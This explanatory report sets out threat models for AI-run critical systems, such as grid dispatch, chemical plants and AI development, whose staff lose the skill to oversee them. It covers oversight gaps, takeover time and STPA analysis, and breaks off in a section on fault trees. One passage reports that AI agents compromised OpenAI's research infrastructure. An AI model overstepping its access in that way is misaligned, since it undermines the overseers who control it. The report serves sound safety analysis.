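# Threat models for critical AI-run systems that people lack the expertise to oversee

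## What does it mean for people to lack the technical capacity to oversee an AI-run system?

Power grids, chemical plants, hospitals and large software services have relied on automatic control for decades, usually supervised by operators who could do the work themselves. AI systems are now taking over more of the operating decisions there, and more of the work of building AI. An AI-run system is one in which AI makes the routine operating decisions, whether or not a person formally approves them. The people in charge of it may come to understand too little to notice when it is wrong, correct it, or run the service without it. A threat model for that situation sets out what could go wrong, by what steps, under what assumptions and with what consequences.

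In a hypothetical control room for a regional electricity network, an AI dispatcher forecasts demand, decides which lines and transformers carry the load, issues the switching orders and sends out repair crews. Six people work each shift, and any of them has the authority to switch the AI off. One evening its orders start to look odd, and the shift leader switches it off. Demand is climbing towards the evening peak, and somebody now has to decide which breaker to close next. The last person on the shift who had done that by hand retired four years ago, and the others once took a course but have never done it themselves. The shift leader still suspects a fault but turns the AI back on after ten minutes, because running the network without it seems worse.

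Parts of this exist already. State Grid Jiaxing, a utility in China's Zhejiang province, has an AI "virtual chief dispatcher" called Qihang, which China Daily (2025) describes as an aid to human dispatchers. It flags anomalies, prepares tickets at a click and sends out work orders automatically. On 30 July 2025, hours after Typhoon Co-may came ashore, dispatcher Cai Yunjie used it to deal with a tripping fault, but Cai was still doing the dispatching. In a pilot in the city of Pinghu, according to a colleague, Qihang cut the time dispatchers spend looking up information by 30 percent, and the utility is extending it to other county subsidiaries. China Daily gives no figure for how well the same dispatchers work without it. Gao Hongchao, a scientist on a national power project, says in Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China's power grid?* that Chinese grids mostly use AI to assist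 decisions, and that a key obstacle to going further is that the law cannot assign responsibility for the tools' errors.

### Predicting a future and assuming one

The hypothetical control room therefore goes beyond present practice, and a threat model has to account for that. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes two ways to do so. The modeller can argue that certain claims about the future are plausible, or can build a conditional threat model by assuming the claims and working out what risk follows. Bales builds a conditional model of a "polycrisis", a cluster of AI harms that make each other worse. Bales assumes without argument that no single actor will dominate the world, that change will stay slow enough for people to engage with, and that no AI agent will pursue its goals without limit. The aim is to show that a path to harm is plausible enough to deserve attention.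 Bales compares this to NASA's practice of studying how a mission could fail without having to prove that it will.

Bales writes about existential catastrophe, which is far larger in scale than a regional blackout, but the same method applies to both. A predictive model of the control room would require an argument that utilities will hand dispatch to AI by some date and that their staff will then forget how to do it. A conditional model assumes both and is used to examine what happens when the AI fails.

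Assuming that the conditions hold saves argument, but it can lead people to overstate the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm follows in one year out of ten when the conditions hold, and that the conditions have a one in five chance of holding. The path then contributes about 2 percent a year to the total risk (0.1 × 0.2), so quoting the 10 percent alone overstates it fivefold. The problem is milder for a single utility because its conditions are mostly facts it can check, such as whether its night shift can dispatch by hand.

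### The four oversight tasks

To check whether people lack the capacity to oversee a system, one must specify which tasks they can't do. Oversight involves four tasks: detecting an error, diagnosing it, intervening, and operating or restoring the service without the AI. In the control room, detection means noticing that the AI is overloading a line. Diagnosis means telling whether a sensor, a forecast or the model itself is at fault. Intervention means blocking the order or switching the AI off. The shift leader managed to detect the error and intervene, but failed to operate or restore the service without the AI.

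European law has the same gap. The AI Act's rule on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can detect anomalies, interpret the output, override it, and stop the system "in a safe state". It does not mention running the service afterwards. A safe stop is a sensible goal for a machine press, but on a power network the load keeps changing after the AI dispatcher stops.

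The companion rule for organisations that use such systems, the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires them to give oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". It rightly treats competence and authority as separate, since the shift leader had plenty of authority but lacked the competence. The rule also leaves duties under other laws in place, so electricity law may still require a grid operator to be able to restore power. Neither article will apply as early as first planned, because an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 sets fixed delays for the high-risk duties, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

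To diagnose a fault, staff need to understand both the plant and the AI, and they can lack either kind of knowledge. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in six other countries distinguish the two in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance for people who run industrial control systems. The agencies warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need in an outage if they rely heavily on AI, and that staff may also lack the expertise to troubleshoot an AI system that malfunctions.

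### Demand, capacity and the gap

How much of this ability is enough depends on the system. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, supply a vocabulary for the comparison. They define oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much of that a process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which includes expertise as well as labour and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between demand and the oversight that people actually achieve:

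oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Capacity is not in the formula because it only limits how much oversight is possible. As Chan and colleagues stress, an organisation can have people who are able to check a system and still skip the checks, to save money or through negligence. They were writing about AI companies that automate their own research, but their terms apply equally well to a control room.

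Some made-up arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. Say the AI dispatcher makes 300 decisions in a twelve-hour shift and a proper check takes ten minutes. Demand is then 50 hours of checking. Four competent dispatchers with no other duties could supply 48. If they in fact check one decision in ten, they achieve 5 hours, and the gap is 45 hours, of which a shortage of capacity explains only 2. Hiring a fifth dispatcher would barely touch it. (Hours are a crude unit, of course. An hour from somebody who can't read the network diagram is worth nothing.)

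Automation can narrow or widen the gap. Chan and colleagues point out that AI can free people's time for oversight, leave fuller logs than human workers do, and make fewer mistakes. It can also produce more work than anyone can review, lead companies to employ fewer people, and leave the remaining staff without the hands-on knowledge they would have used to spot errors. This loss of knowledge reinforces itself, because people understand a system less when they oversee it less. CIGRÉ, an international body of power-system engineers, has warned that reducing human oversight of grid-control decisions can diminish understanding of the operational effects of AI-driven outcomes.

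### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how capable operators end up unable to oversee an automated system. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from flight decks. In Bainbridge's account, a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates everything that can be automated. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that comes down to watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

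Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill to steady the process and mental skill to find the fault. Manual skill deteriorates without use, especially fine timing. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while novices made it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may be a novice again, and will then have trouble telling whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. Finally, operators need to know what the plant is currently doing. In manual plants, they might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an emergency leaves no time for it. Yet an emergency requires more skill than ordinary running, because something has already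 gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling.

Watching the system is no easier. Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms therefore have to detect problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Plants have tried making operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

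The worst difficulty is judging the computer's decisions. The plant uses a computer because it weighs more factors, faster, than the operator can, so the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only ask whether they look acceptable. And if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose decision to follow when the operator and the computer disagree. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". The most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may therefore require the greatest spending on operator training.

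This argument rests on a few experiments and a good deal of experience in industrial plants. It includes no measure of how quickly skills fade and no count of failed takeovers, and research on skill loss under AI is separate and more recent. Still, a review some thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained in the three domains it examined, even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends the argument, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps with little direction.

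The problem has probably become harder in one respect since 1983. Bainbridge's computer followed fully specified rules, so an engineer with enough time could check its decisions against them afterwards. This check isn't possible for a model that learned from data, because nobody has written out the rules it follows.

### Five causes of shortfall

Several different failings are bundled together in that argument, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

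Some dispatchers used to run the network by hand and no longer can. This is deskilling, and practice should reverse it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the system by hand for a short period in every shift, or using a simulator where that is impossible.

Refresher training can't help dispatchers who joined after the AI arrived, because they never learned the skill in the first place. The AI did the work that would have taught them. Bainbridge anticipated this problem, observing that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have. Classroom theory is a poor substitute, since people neither understand nor remember much of it without practical exercises. These dispatchers need a long period of real or realistic work without the AI, preferably beside someone who knows how to do it. That training has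 to happen before the people who can teach it retire.

A utility might also have two excellent manual dispatchers but need twelve. More practice for those two would help very little. The utility has to recruit, train and keep more people. Until it does, it could be left with no one who can dispatch manually if one resigns and the other gets the flu.

Training also does little when the system moves faster than people can. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge insisted on a reliable automatic response, whatever the expense. If none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she held that the process should not be built. When failures develop somewhat more slowly, thoroughly rehearsed manual responses can give operators more time. AI agents cause a milder form of this problem by generating output faster than users can meaningfully review it, as Mitchell and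 colleagues describe. In that case, the organisation can also slow the agent down.

Finally, the skill may never have existed, because the AI works in ways that surpass the best human experts. Chan and colleagues give the example of automated research whose results rest on mathematics new to its human readers. Training cannot restore a skill that nobody had, but the organisation can hold the AI to methods that people can follow, which Bainbridge conceded may be technically less efficient. It can also check results instead of reasoning, or restrict what the AI may do. Training is still worth keeping, though, because dispatchers who could never match the AI's schedule, or find the flaw in it, may still be able to learn to keep the power on with a cruder and more expensive schedule.

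### Levels of authority and the protection layer

How much harm a lack of technical capacity can do depends on what the AI is allowed to do by itself. At the lowest level of authority, the AI advises and a person acts. At the next level, it acts once a person approves, and at the highest it acts alone. Functions within one product can have different levels. Qihang, for example, assists with faults but sends out work orders automatically. CISA uses two broader categories, passive and active. Recommendations from passive systems can go through a plant's ordinary procedure for changes. Active systems directly influence control, and problems with them can escalate before operators become aware of them.

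The lower levels of autonomy are less safe than they look. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. An operator who approves everything is in effect letting the AI act alone. Even when the AI only gives advice, a dispatcher who has no other way of deciding what to do has to follow it.

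Beneath all three levels, many plants have a protection layer, which is equipment that responds to physical conditions such as pressure and brings the plant to a safe state independently of the AI. A relief valve opens at a set pressure. A relay on a power line trips a breaker when the current passes a set value. Both work even if everyone in the control room has misunderstood the situation. CISA advises keeping AI out of this role and says that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial control. It also advises that every AI-enabled process be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, although manual operation requires people who can still run the process by hand.

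A protection layer limits damage only where a simple device can measure the danger. The relay protects the transformer by cutting off customers, and a dispatcher or the AI then has to reconnect them. If the AI can also change the relay's settings, the layer is no longer independent. Some AI-run systems have no such layer. When software ranks hospital patients by urgency, or an AI system writes code for its own successor, no simple measurement can trigger an automatic shutoff, so a person or another program has to catch every error that matters.

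## How much of critical infrastructure do AI systems run today?

As of late 2026, AI runs fairly little physical infrastructure. It mostly advises operators or adjusts one process within limits that engineers have set. In software, it already does much of the work, and it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. A single percentage for "critical infrastructure" would hide this difference, so it is more useful to establish what AI is allowed to do by itself in each sector and who or what can still stop it.

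Even so, adoption is moving quickly. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 3 December 2026), argues that it is outpacing the ability to safeguard against the risks. The paper compares this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to many cyber threats that they still struggle with. It also points out that power grids and communications networks increasingly need AI, which itself needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A blackout that outlasted a data centre's backup power could therefore, in principle, disable the AI dispatcher meant to help end it.

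Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) also find, in *SoK*, a review from the Australian research agency CSIRO, that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative AI and AI agents faster than assurance methods are maturing. Lee (2026) makes the same complaint about industrial plants in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, though Lee heads Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring to them. These are specialists' judgements about relative speed, which is hard to measure, and they don't show how much control organisations have already given AI.

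### AI and ordinary automation

Most of the automation in a power station or refinery isn't AI. The workhorse is the PID controller, which engineers have used for about a century. It measures the error *e*, the gap between a set value (a tank level, say) and the actual one, and computes a correction:

correction = K₁ × e + K₂ × (the sum of e over time) + K₃ × (the rate at which e is changing)

Engineers choose the three constants in a PID controller. Many plants add advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and adjusts the PID controllers' setpoints. Engineers can write down and inspect the rules in both cases. With reinforcement learning, a form of AI, engineers instead write a scoring rule, and the program learns by trial and error which actions score well.

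Plans are also easy to mistake for deployments. In 2024, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, described operators as seeking to integrate AI across their enterprises. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa surveyed 534 decision makers at manufacturers in 2021, and 42 percent expected AI to have a significant effect on industrial autonomy within three years. That figure measures expectations, so it can't be used to estimate how many plants run on AI.

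### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, AI directly controls a distillation column that separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady while the process uses as much waste heat and as little steam as possible, and a sudden change in the weather can upset this balance. Experienced operators used to set the two valves by hand because neither PID nor advanced process control could manage them.

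Yokogawa (2022) describes how the company and JSR, the plant's owner at the time, gave that job to a reinforcement-learning program called FKDPP. The program learned on a simulator built from the plant's design data. The companies then compared its choices with past operating records and live data, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. For a while, operators entered its proposed valve settings themselves. The AI then set the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Staff monitored it and, according to the companies, basically didn't have to intervene. The plant's interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment stayed in place.

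JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials that April, and the new company formally adopted the system in March 2023 after almost a year of further testing. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system kept control stable through outdoor temperature changes of about 40°C and used 40 percent less steam than manual control. Yokogawa called this the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning to control a plant directly. The system has since become routine, according to *"A world's first" is now routine*, a later Yokogawa customer case study. It has high but narrow authority, since it works only two valves and its control model operates within 5 percent either side of the target level.

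All of this comes from the seller and a satisfied customer. The documents include no log of faults and no count of how often operators switched the AI off. They also differ on a point relevant to robustness. The 2023 announcement says the same control model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but the case study says a new, more stable version started up after the shutdown in spring 2022. There may have been two shutdowns, or the announcement may have left out some retuning.

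The plant's staff say in the case study that if anything goes wrong, they can simply stop the AI and return to the normal control system. But that system never managed the two valves, so somebody would have to work them by hand. Operators were ready to do that in 2022. During the 35-day test, several phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They are now comfortable leaving it alone, which may reflect the AI's good performance, their own fading vigilance, or both.

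The loss of expertise at this plant began for reasons other than AI. In 2022 Masataka Masutani, who ran production technology at JSR, said that the people who keep petrochemical plants safe were ageing and that there was a lack of people to replace them. A year later Masutani named the retirement of experienced staff as a challenge for the industry. Masutani gave no headcount either time, so we can't tell from these statements how fast the expertise is being lost. They suggest that a plant may adopt AI partly because its experts are leaving, in which case refusing the AI would not bring them back.

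### Electricity, water and nuclear power

Qihang, the virtual dispatcher in Jiaxing, is the electricity sector's counterpart, but it has less authority over the physical process. Human dispatchers still handle faults, with protective relays as a backstop. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* lists uses among American infrastructure operators, including dashboards that supplement control-room software, real-time load management and, recently, decision-support tools made up of several AI agents. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, similarly describe monitoring, predictive maintenance and decision support. They warn that AI built for statistically familiar uncertainty struggles during cascading failures, when grid operators most need help.

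Lee reports that early adopters in manufacturing, power grids and data centres are moving AI from a supporting role into the control loop, where it can change what equipment does. Other operators are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms, though "exploring" may not mean live trials, and Lee names no site. The CSIRO review describes a grid assistant that recommends an unsafe switching action after an attacker tampers with its sources, but this is a hypothetical scenario.

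Water utilities are adopting AI to forecast and to spot anomalies. These uses are advisory, and operators and conventional controllers still run the pumps and valves. This is a general description of use, so it doesn't show how far any particular utility has gone. Pendleton and colleagues observe that a failed AI model at a bank may cause an unneeded fraud alert, while a failed AI-enabled control system at a utility may cut off power and water.

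In nuclear power, autonomy is still found largely in designs rather than operating plants. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), both psychologists at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, expect operators of advanced reactors to supervise highly automated systems and perform few manual actions in routine running. They name no reactor that AI controls, and much of the automation they discuss would be conventional. Some designs would put several reactors, even at different sites, under one remote control centre. Others would rely on passive safety features and leave operators little more than a basic shutdown control. Morrow and Hughes Green caution that lean staffing and duties split between vendors and plant owners can strain an organisation's knowledge of its own plant, which could happen even without AI.

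### Hospitals and banks

Many hospitals use AI to sort alarms and flag abnormal results, usually with a clinician making the final decision. Although the software formally has the lowest level of authority, its ranking determines whom the clinician sees first, and a patient it wrongly ranks last may wait a long time for a decision.

Banks give AI more authority over smaller decisions. A fraud model can hold a card payment before any person sees it, since nobody could review every payment as it comes in. Staff deal with the complaints, and a wrongly blocked payment can usually go through later. A high level of authority is therefore weak evidence by itself that an AI-run system is dangerous, because the danger also depends on how much harm one decision can do and whether anyone can undo it.

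### The Bun port

AI use has gone much further in software. Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes translating 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He was the only engineer on the job and supervised up to about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at once. Anthropic bought Bun in 2025, so Sumner was testing his employer's product. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

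Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in Zig should map to Rust, then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file. Two others, which were given only the changes and none of the translator's reasoning, looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. Sumner watched the process and changed the instructions when it went wrong, such as when Claude was putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile.

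The finished change added just over a million lines, an average of 64 lines a minute for 11 days. Sumner read much of the code alongside the original but could not have read it all at that speed. The main safeguard was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. Sumner merged the code once every test passed.

Even so, 19 known faults got through, all since fixed. In one, a line that ran in every version of the Zig program disappeared from the release version in Rust, because similar-looking commands behave differently in the two languages. The Rust program also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has run on it since June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed the change.

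This case of one person overseeing 64 agents is atypical. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun by hand, and he had the old program to compare against and tests that predated the port. The new code follows the old so closely that anyone who understands one can understand the other. A team that asks AI for a new system has none of these advantages unless it builds them.

### AI development

AI companies report similar proportions of AI-written code, but the figures measure different things. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 25 percent in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Human developers review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. OpenAI's president gave a looser estimate of 80 percent in a conference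 remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too. The share is about 90 percent for Claude Code itself. Its developers say that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

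AI now also helps keep large computing systems running. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some background text. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. The engineer still chose the problem and granted the access.

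The amount of code AI systems write is a poor measure of how much they decide. Anthropic says Claude "leads" only 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Yet over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. People still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. On 20 July, for example, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

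AI agents now produce more work than people can easily review. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Over the same period, junior posts made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, though the timing alone doesn't prove the agents caused this. Hiring managers there now put more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise in a particular field.

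## How is a threat model for this situation built?

AI-run systems differ in how much authority the AI has and in what can still stop it, so each service needs its own threat model. Building one takes nine steps:

1. Name the service and the unacceptable loss.
2. State the assumptions.
3. Draw who and what controls the system.
4. List the skill, people and time that each oversight task needs.
5. Measure what exists.
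6. Choose triggering events.
7. Follow each path from trigger to loss.
8. Estimate how likely the path is.
9. Turn the result into requirements.

Safety engineers have done most of this for decades. Measuring what people can do needs the most care here, because diagrams and staff lists don't show whether anyone can still do the work.

### The loss and the assumptions

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) distinguishes a loss from a hazard. A loss is any outcome unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, such as deaths or days without electricity. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The operators of a nuclear plant, for instance, can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not where the wind carries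 it.

For the hypothetical control room, the loss might be 100,000 customers without power for more than a day. The hazard is that neither the AI nor the staff are keeping the network within its limits. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to leave causes out of the hazard. An analyst who wrote "the AI dispatcher fails" as the hazard would overlook the case where a worried shift leader switches off a working AI and no one can take over.

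The choice of which loss to prevent also determines how well people have to perform. Dispatchers need less skill if they are allowed to use rolling blackouts, as long as hospitals and most homes keep power.

Engineers word a model's assumptions so that people can later check whether they still hold. For example, Leveson's specification for TCAS, a system that helps pilots avoid mid-air collisions, includes the assumption that traffic would not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile for 20 years, which anyone with current traffic figures can check.

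Someone has to check that the assumptions behind safety arrangements hold. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. The safety arrangements assumed that two air traffic controllers would be on duty, but the Swiss centre responsible had not followed this rule at night for some time. They also assumed that the airline trained its pilots to follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, when it contradicted the controller, but the airline had long failed to do so. According to Leveson and Thomas, apparently either nobody was responsible for checking that training or whoever was responsible wasn't checking it.

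The control room's assumptions might be that the AI makes the routine decisions for ten years, that the utility keeps 30 dispatchers, that the vendor can restore a failed AI within 72 hours, and that the telephones work in a blackout. Each assumption needs a named person to check it.

### Who and what controls the network

In STPA, the analyst next draws a control structure. Controllers go above the things they control, with arrows pointing down for commands and up for feedback. Each controller acts on a picture of what is happening below, and that picture can be wrong. The software of the Mars Polar Lander treated false signals from the spacecraft's unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors had behaved as expected, but nobody had put that behaviour into the software's requirements. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading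 to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the point to AI, where a loss can follow even when every component in the control loop works properly.

In the diagram of the control room, the lines and transformers go at the bottom. Protective relays and the AI dispatcher act on them directly. The human dispatchers, the shift leader, the utility's managers and the regulator go above the AI. The diagram also includes the vendor, because it can control the AI through remote updates, and anyone who can change the relay settings.

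The analyst should label each link between people and AI with the AI's level of authority. Sharma and Pursiainen describe AI that needs approval, AI that a person supervises and can interrupt, AI that works within goals and limits that people have set, and AI that acts alone. They recommend letting the AI act alone to balance loads within milliseconds, and requiring approval before it restores service after a failure. That's sensible, but restoration is rare, so the people approving it may have had very little practice.

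A drawing can also reveal missing links. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally, with its controls reconstructed from public documents. The documents named someone with authority to widen a deployment temporarily before an audit, but nobody with authority to narrow one. They also described monitoring that could lag by 30 minutes, which is a long time for a fast-acting agent. Carlucci and colleagues caution that companies may have filled such gaps without saying so publicly.

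An arrow in the drawing means only that a command can travel that way. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that anyone will obey it, and analysts should be just as wary of assuming that the people shown are competent. The box marked "dispatchers" looks the same whether six or 27 of them can run the network.

### What each task needs, and what exists

In this invented example, the control room has five crews of six, or 30 staff. Running the network without the AI takes four people at a time on twelve-hour shifts, so covering the 72 hours takes eight able dispatchers. The table lists what each oversight task requires and the drill results after ten years.

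| Oversight task | Skill | People needed | Time allowed | Drill result in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | See that an order will overload a line | 1 on each shift | 5 minutes | Staff find 30% of planted errors |
| Diagnose | Tell a bad sensor from a bad forecast or a faulty model | 1 on call at all times | 15 minutes | 2 of 30 can do it |
| Intervene | Block an order or switch the AI off | 1 on each shift | 1 minute | All 30 can do it |
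| Operate or restore | Run the network by hand | 8 for 72 hours | 20 minutes to take over | 6 of 30 can do it |

At the start, 27 of the 30 could run the network by hand. After five years it was 12, and after ten it was six. The number fell below eight at around year eight, while the headcount never changed. A manager reading the staff list would have seen nothing wrong. (How fast real skills fade is a matter for evidence, and these numbers aren't any.)

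Even in year five, the margin was smaller than it looked. If a quarter of the 12 able dispatchers were ill, on leave or stuck behind fallen trees, only nine would turn up to fill eight places.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a framework for keeping services running when their AI fails, does not count a fallback as a control if a firm has documented it but not resourced it. People count as a fallback only if the firm keeps enough of them, they can still work without the AI, and they practise often enough.

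A utility that waits for the number to reach eight has waited too long, because training takes time. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give the accounting:

future capacity = current capacity that survives + training that has taken effect

Suppose an organisation loses 10 percent of its capacity each period and new training takes four periods to add capacity. The existing staff must last through three periods of decline, so the organisation must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372 times what it needs. Between years five and ten, the control room loses about 13 percent of its able dispatchers a year. If training a new one takes four years, the control room needs about 12 when training starts to avoid falling below eight before the trainees are ready. It has 12 in year five, so training must start immediately, even though the drill result looks comfortable.

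To measure detection, the utility can plant known errors in copies of the AI's orders and count how many the staff find. It also has to count false alarms, since a dispatcher who objects to every order will catch every error. In Gan and Gan's model, equally skilled people detect 21.5 percent of errors if they raise false alarms on 5 percent of sound work, and 50.6 percent if they raise them on 20 percent. The tests should also reproduce an ordinary workload, because, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, notes, productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

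Staff should take the test without their usual automated checks. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation chooses how much human practice to pay for. When its automated checker improved, detection with the checker working rose from 86.8 to 99.3 percent, but the organisation stopped paying for routine practice. Detection at the moment the checker failed was then 21.5 percent, compared with 75.0 percent for an organisation with the weaker checker. Real organisations may do better or worse, but the example shows how good detection with the checker running can hide poor detection without it.

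### Takeover time

Takeover time runs from when the AI is lost or rejected until people are holding the system in a safe state by other means. A utility can measure it in a drill, starting the clock when the drill leader removes the AI, preferably without warning, and stopping it when the network is back within its limits and staying there. Stopping the clock when somebody presses the "manual" button would leave out the time people need to stabilize the network.

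The average drill time can mislead. If ten drills average 16 minutes against a limit of 20, but three exceed the limit, the crew has met its target on average but would have lost the network three times.

Takeover is also only the last part of the delay. Thapa and colleagues argue that the useful measure for infrastructure is the time from the start of unsafe AI behaviour to its containment, including the time people spend interpreting an alert, passing it on and getting a decision approved. For the control room, the condition is:

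time to detect + time to diagnose + time to intervene + takeover time < time until harm

With the limits in the table, the left side is 5 + 15 + 1 + 20, or 41 minutes. If an overloaded transformer can survive for 30 minutes, the plan fails even when the staff meet every limit. Switching the AI off first and diagnosing the fault later would cut the total to 26 minutes, but this works only if somebody can run the network in the meantime.

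### Triggering events and paths to the loss

A threat model should cover the AI stopping, the AI giving bad orders while it keeps running, and somebody wrongly switching off an AI that is working properly. It should also include events that take away the tools people would use in the AI's place. FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability, studied how utilities would restore power after losing the software that lets operators see and control the network (FERC and NERC, 2017). Their study covers backup power, analytical support and training. A utility with an AI dispatcher would also need to ask who could do the AI's calculations.

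The length of outages matters as well as their frequency. An AI that is unavailable for ten minutes every day has about the same average availability as one that is unavailable for two and a half days once a year, but only the longer outage forces people to run the network through several nights.

In STPA, the analyst considers four ways each command in the drawing could be unsafe. Someone may fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or end it too soon or too late. For example, nobody may notice the overload, so the dispatcher never gives the command to switch the AI off. A shift leader may give it when no one on duty can take over, or after the transformer has already failed. On the evening described at the start, the shift leader reversed it after ten minutes without finding out whether the AI was faulty. A search for broken parts would miss several of these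 paths to harm.

The analyst then writes out each path as a chain of events. In one hypothetical case, a storm makes the demand forecast wrong and the AI overloads a power line. The dispatcher doesn't notice, and a relay disconnects the line. The current shifts to neighbouring lines, and relays begin to disconnect those too. The shift leader switches the AI off, but nobody on duty knows the order in which to reconnect the lines. The utility can test each step in the chain, including whether dispatchers would notice the overload and whether they know the reconnection order.

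Thapa and colleagues' five risk dimensions help the analyst look beyond the control room: new abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders, ways into the system through data, models and suppliers, the spread of failures between systems, who actually has control, and the organisation's capacity to respond. In their hypothetical case of the grid assistant with tampered sources, a hurried operator accepts the assistant's advice. The resulting action strains neighbouring systems, and confusion over whether the vendor or the utility is responsible delays the response. An analyst who modelled only the control room could easily leave out the supplier and the neighbouring systems.

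The framework is less useful for skill loss. It is a security framework that includes accidents only when they intersect with security concerns, so it largely excludes bad decisions an AI makes without any attacker. Skill erosion is one of the 50 questions that Thapa and colleagues used to sort the literature, and they later merged it with three others under "workforce capability gaps". The framework doesn't help a utility work out that it needs eight dispatchers. Its evidence is also uneven. Thapa and colleagues assigned 157 sources to new capabilities but only 35 to response capacity and 23 to the spread of failures, with some sources counted more than once. They stress that these counts reflect what people have published, not how often incidents happen.

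### Estimating a path

Fault trees are the traditional way to estimate the probability of a path to a loss. The analyst puts the loss at the top and works down through the events that could cause it. An OR gate joins events that could each cause the event above, and an AND gate joins events that must all happen to cause it. If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate.

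Suppose the AI dispatcher makes two serious errors a year. An undetected error requires the AI to make a mistake and the staff to miss it:

undetected errors a year = serious errors a year × share that staff miss

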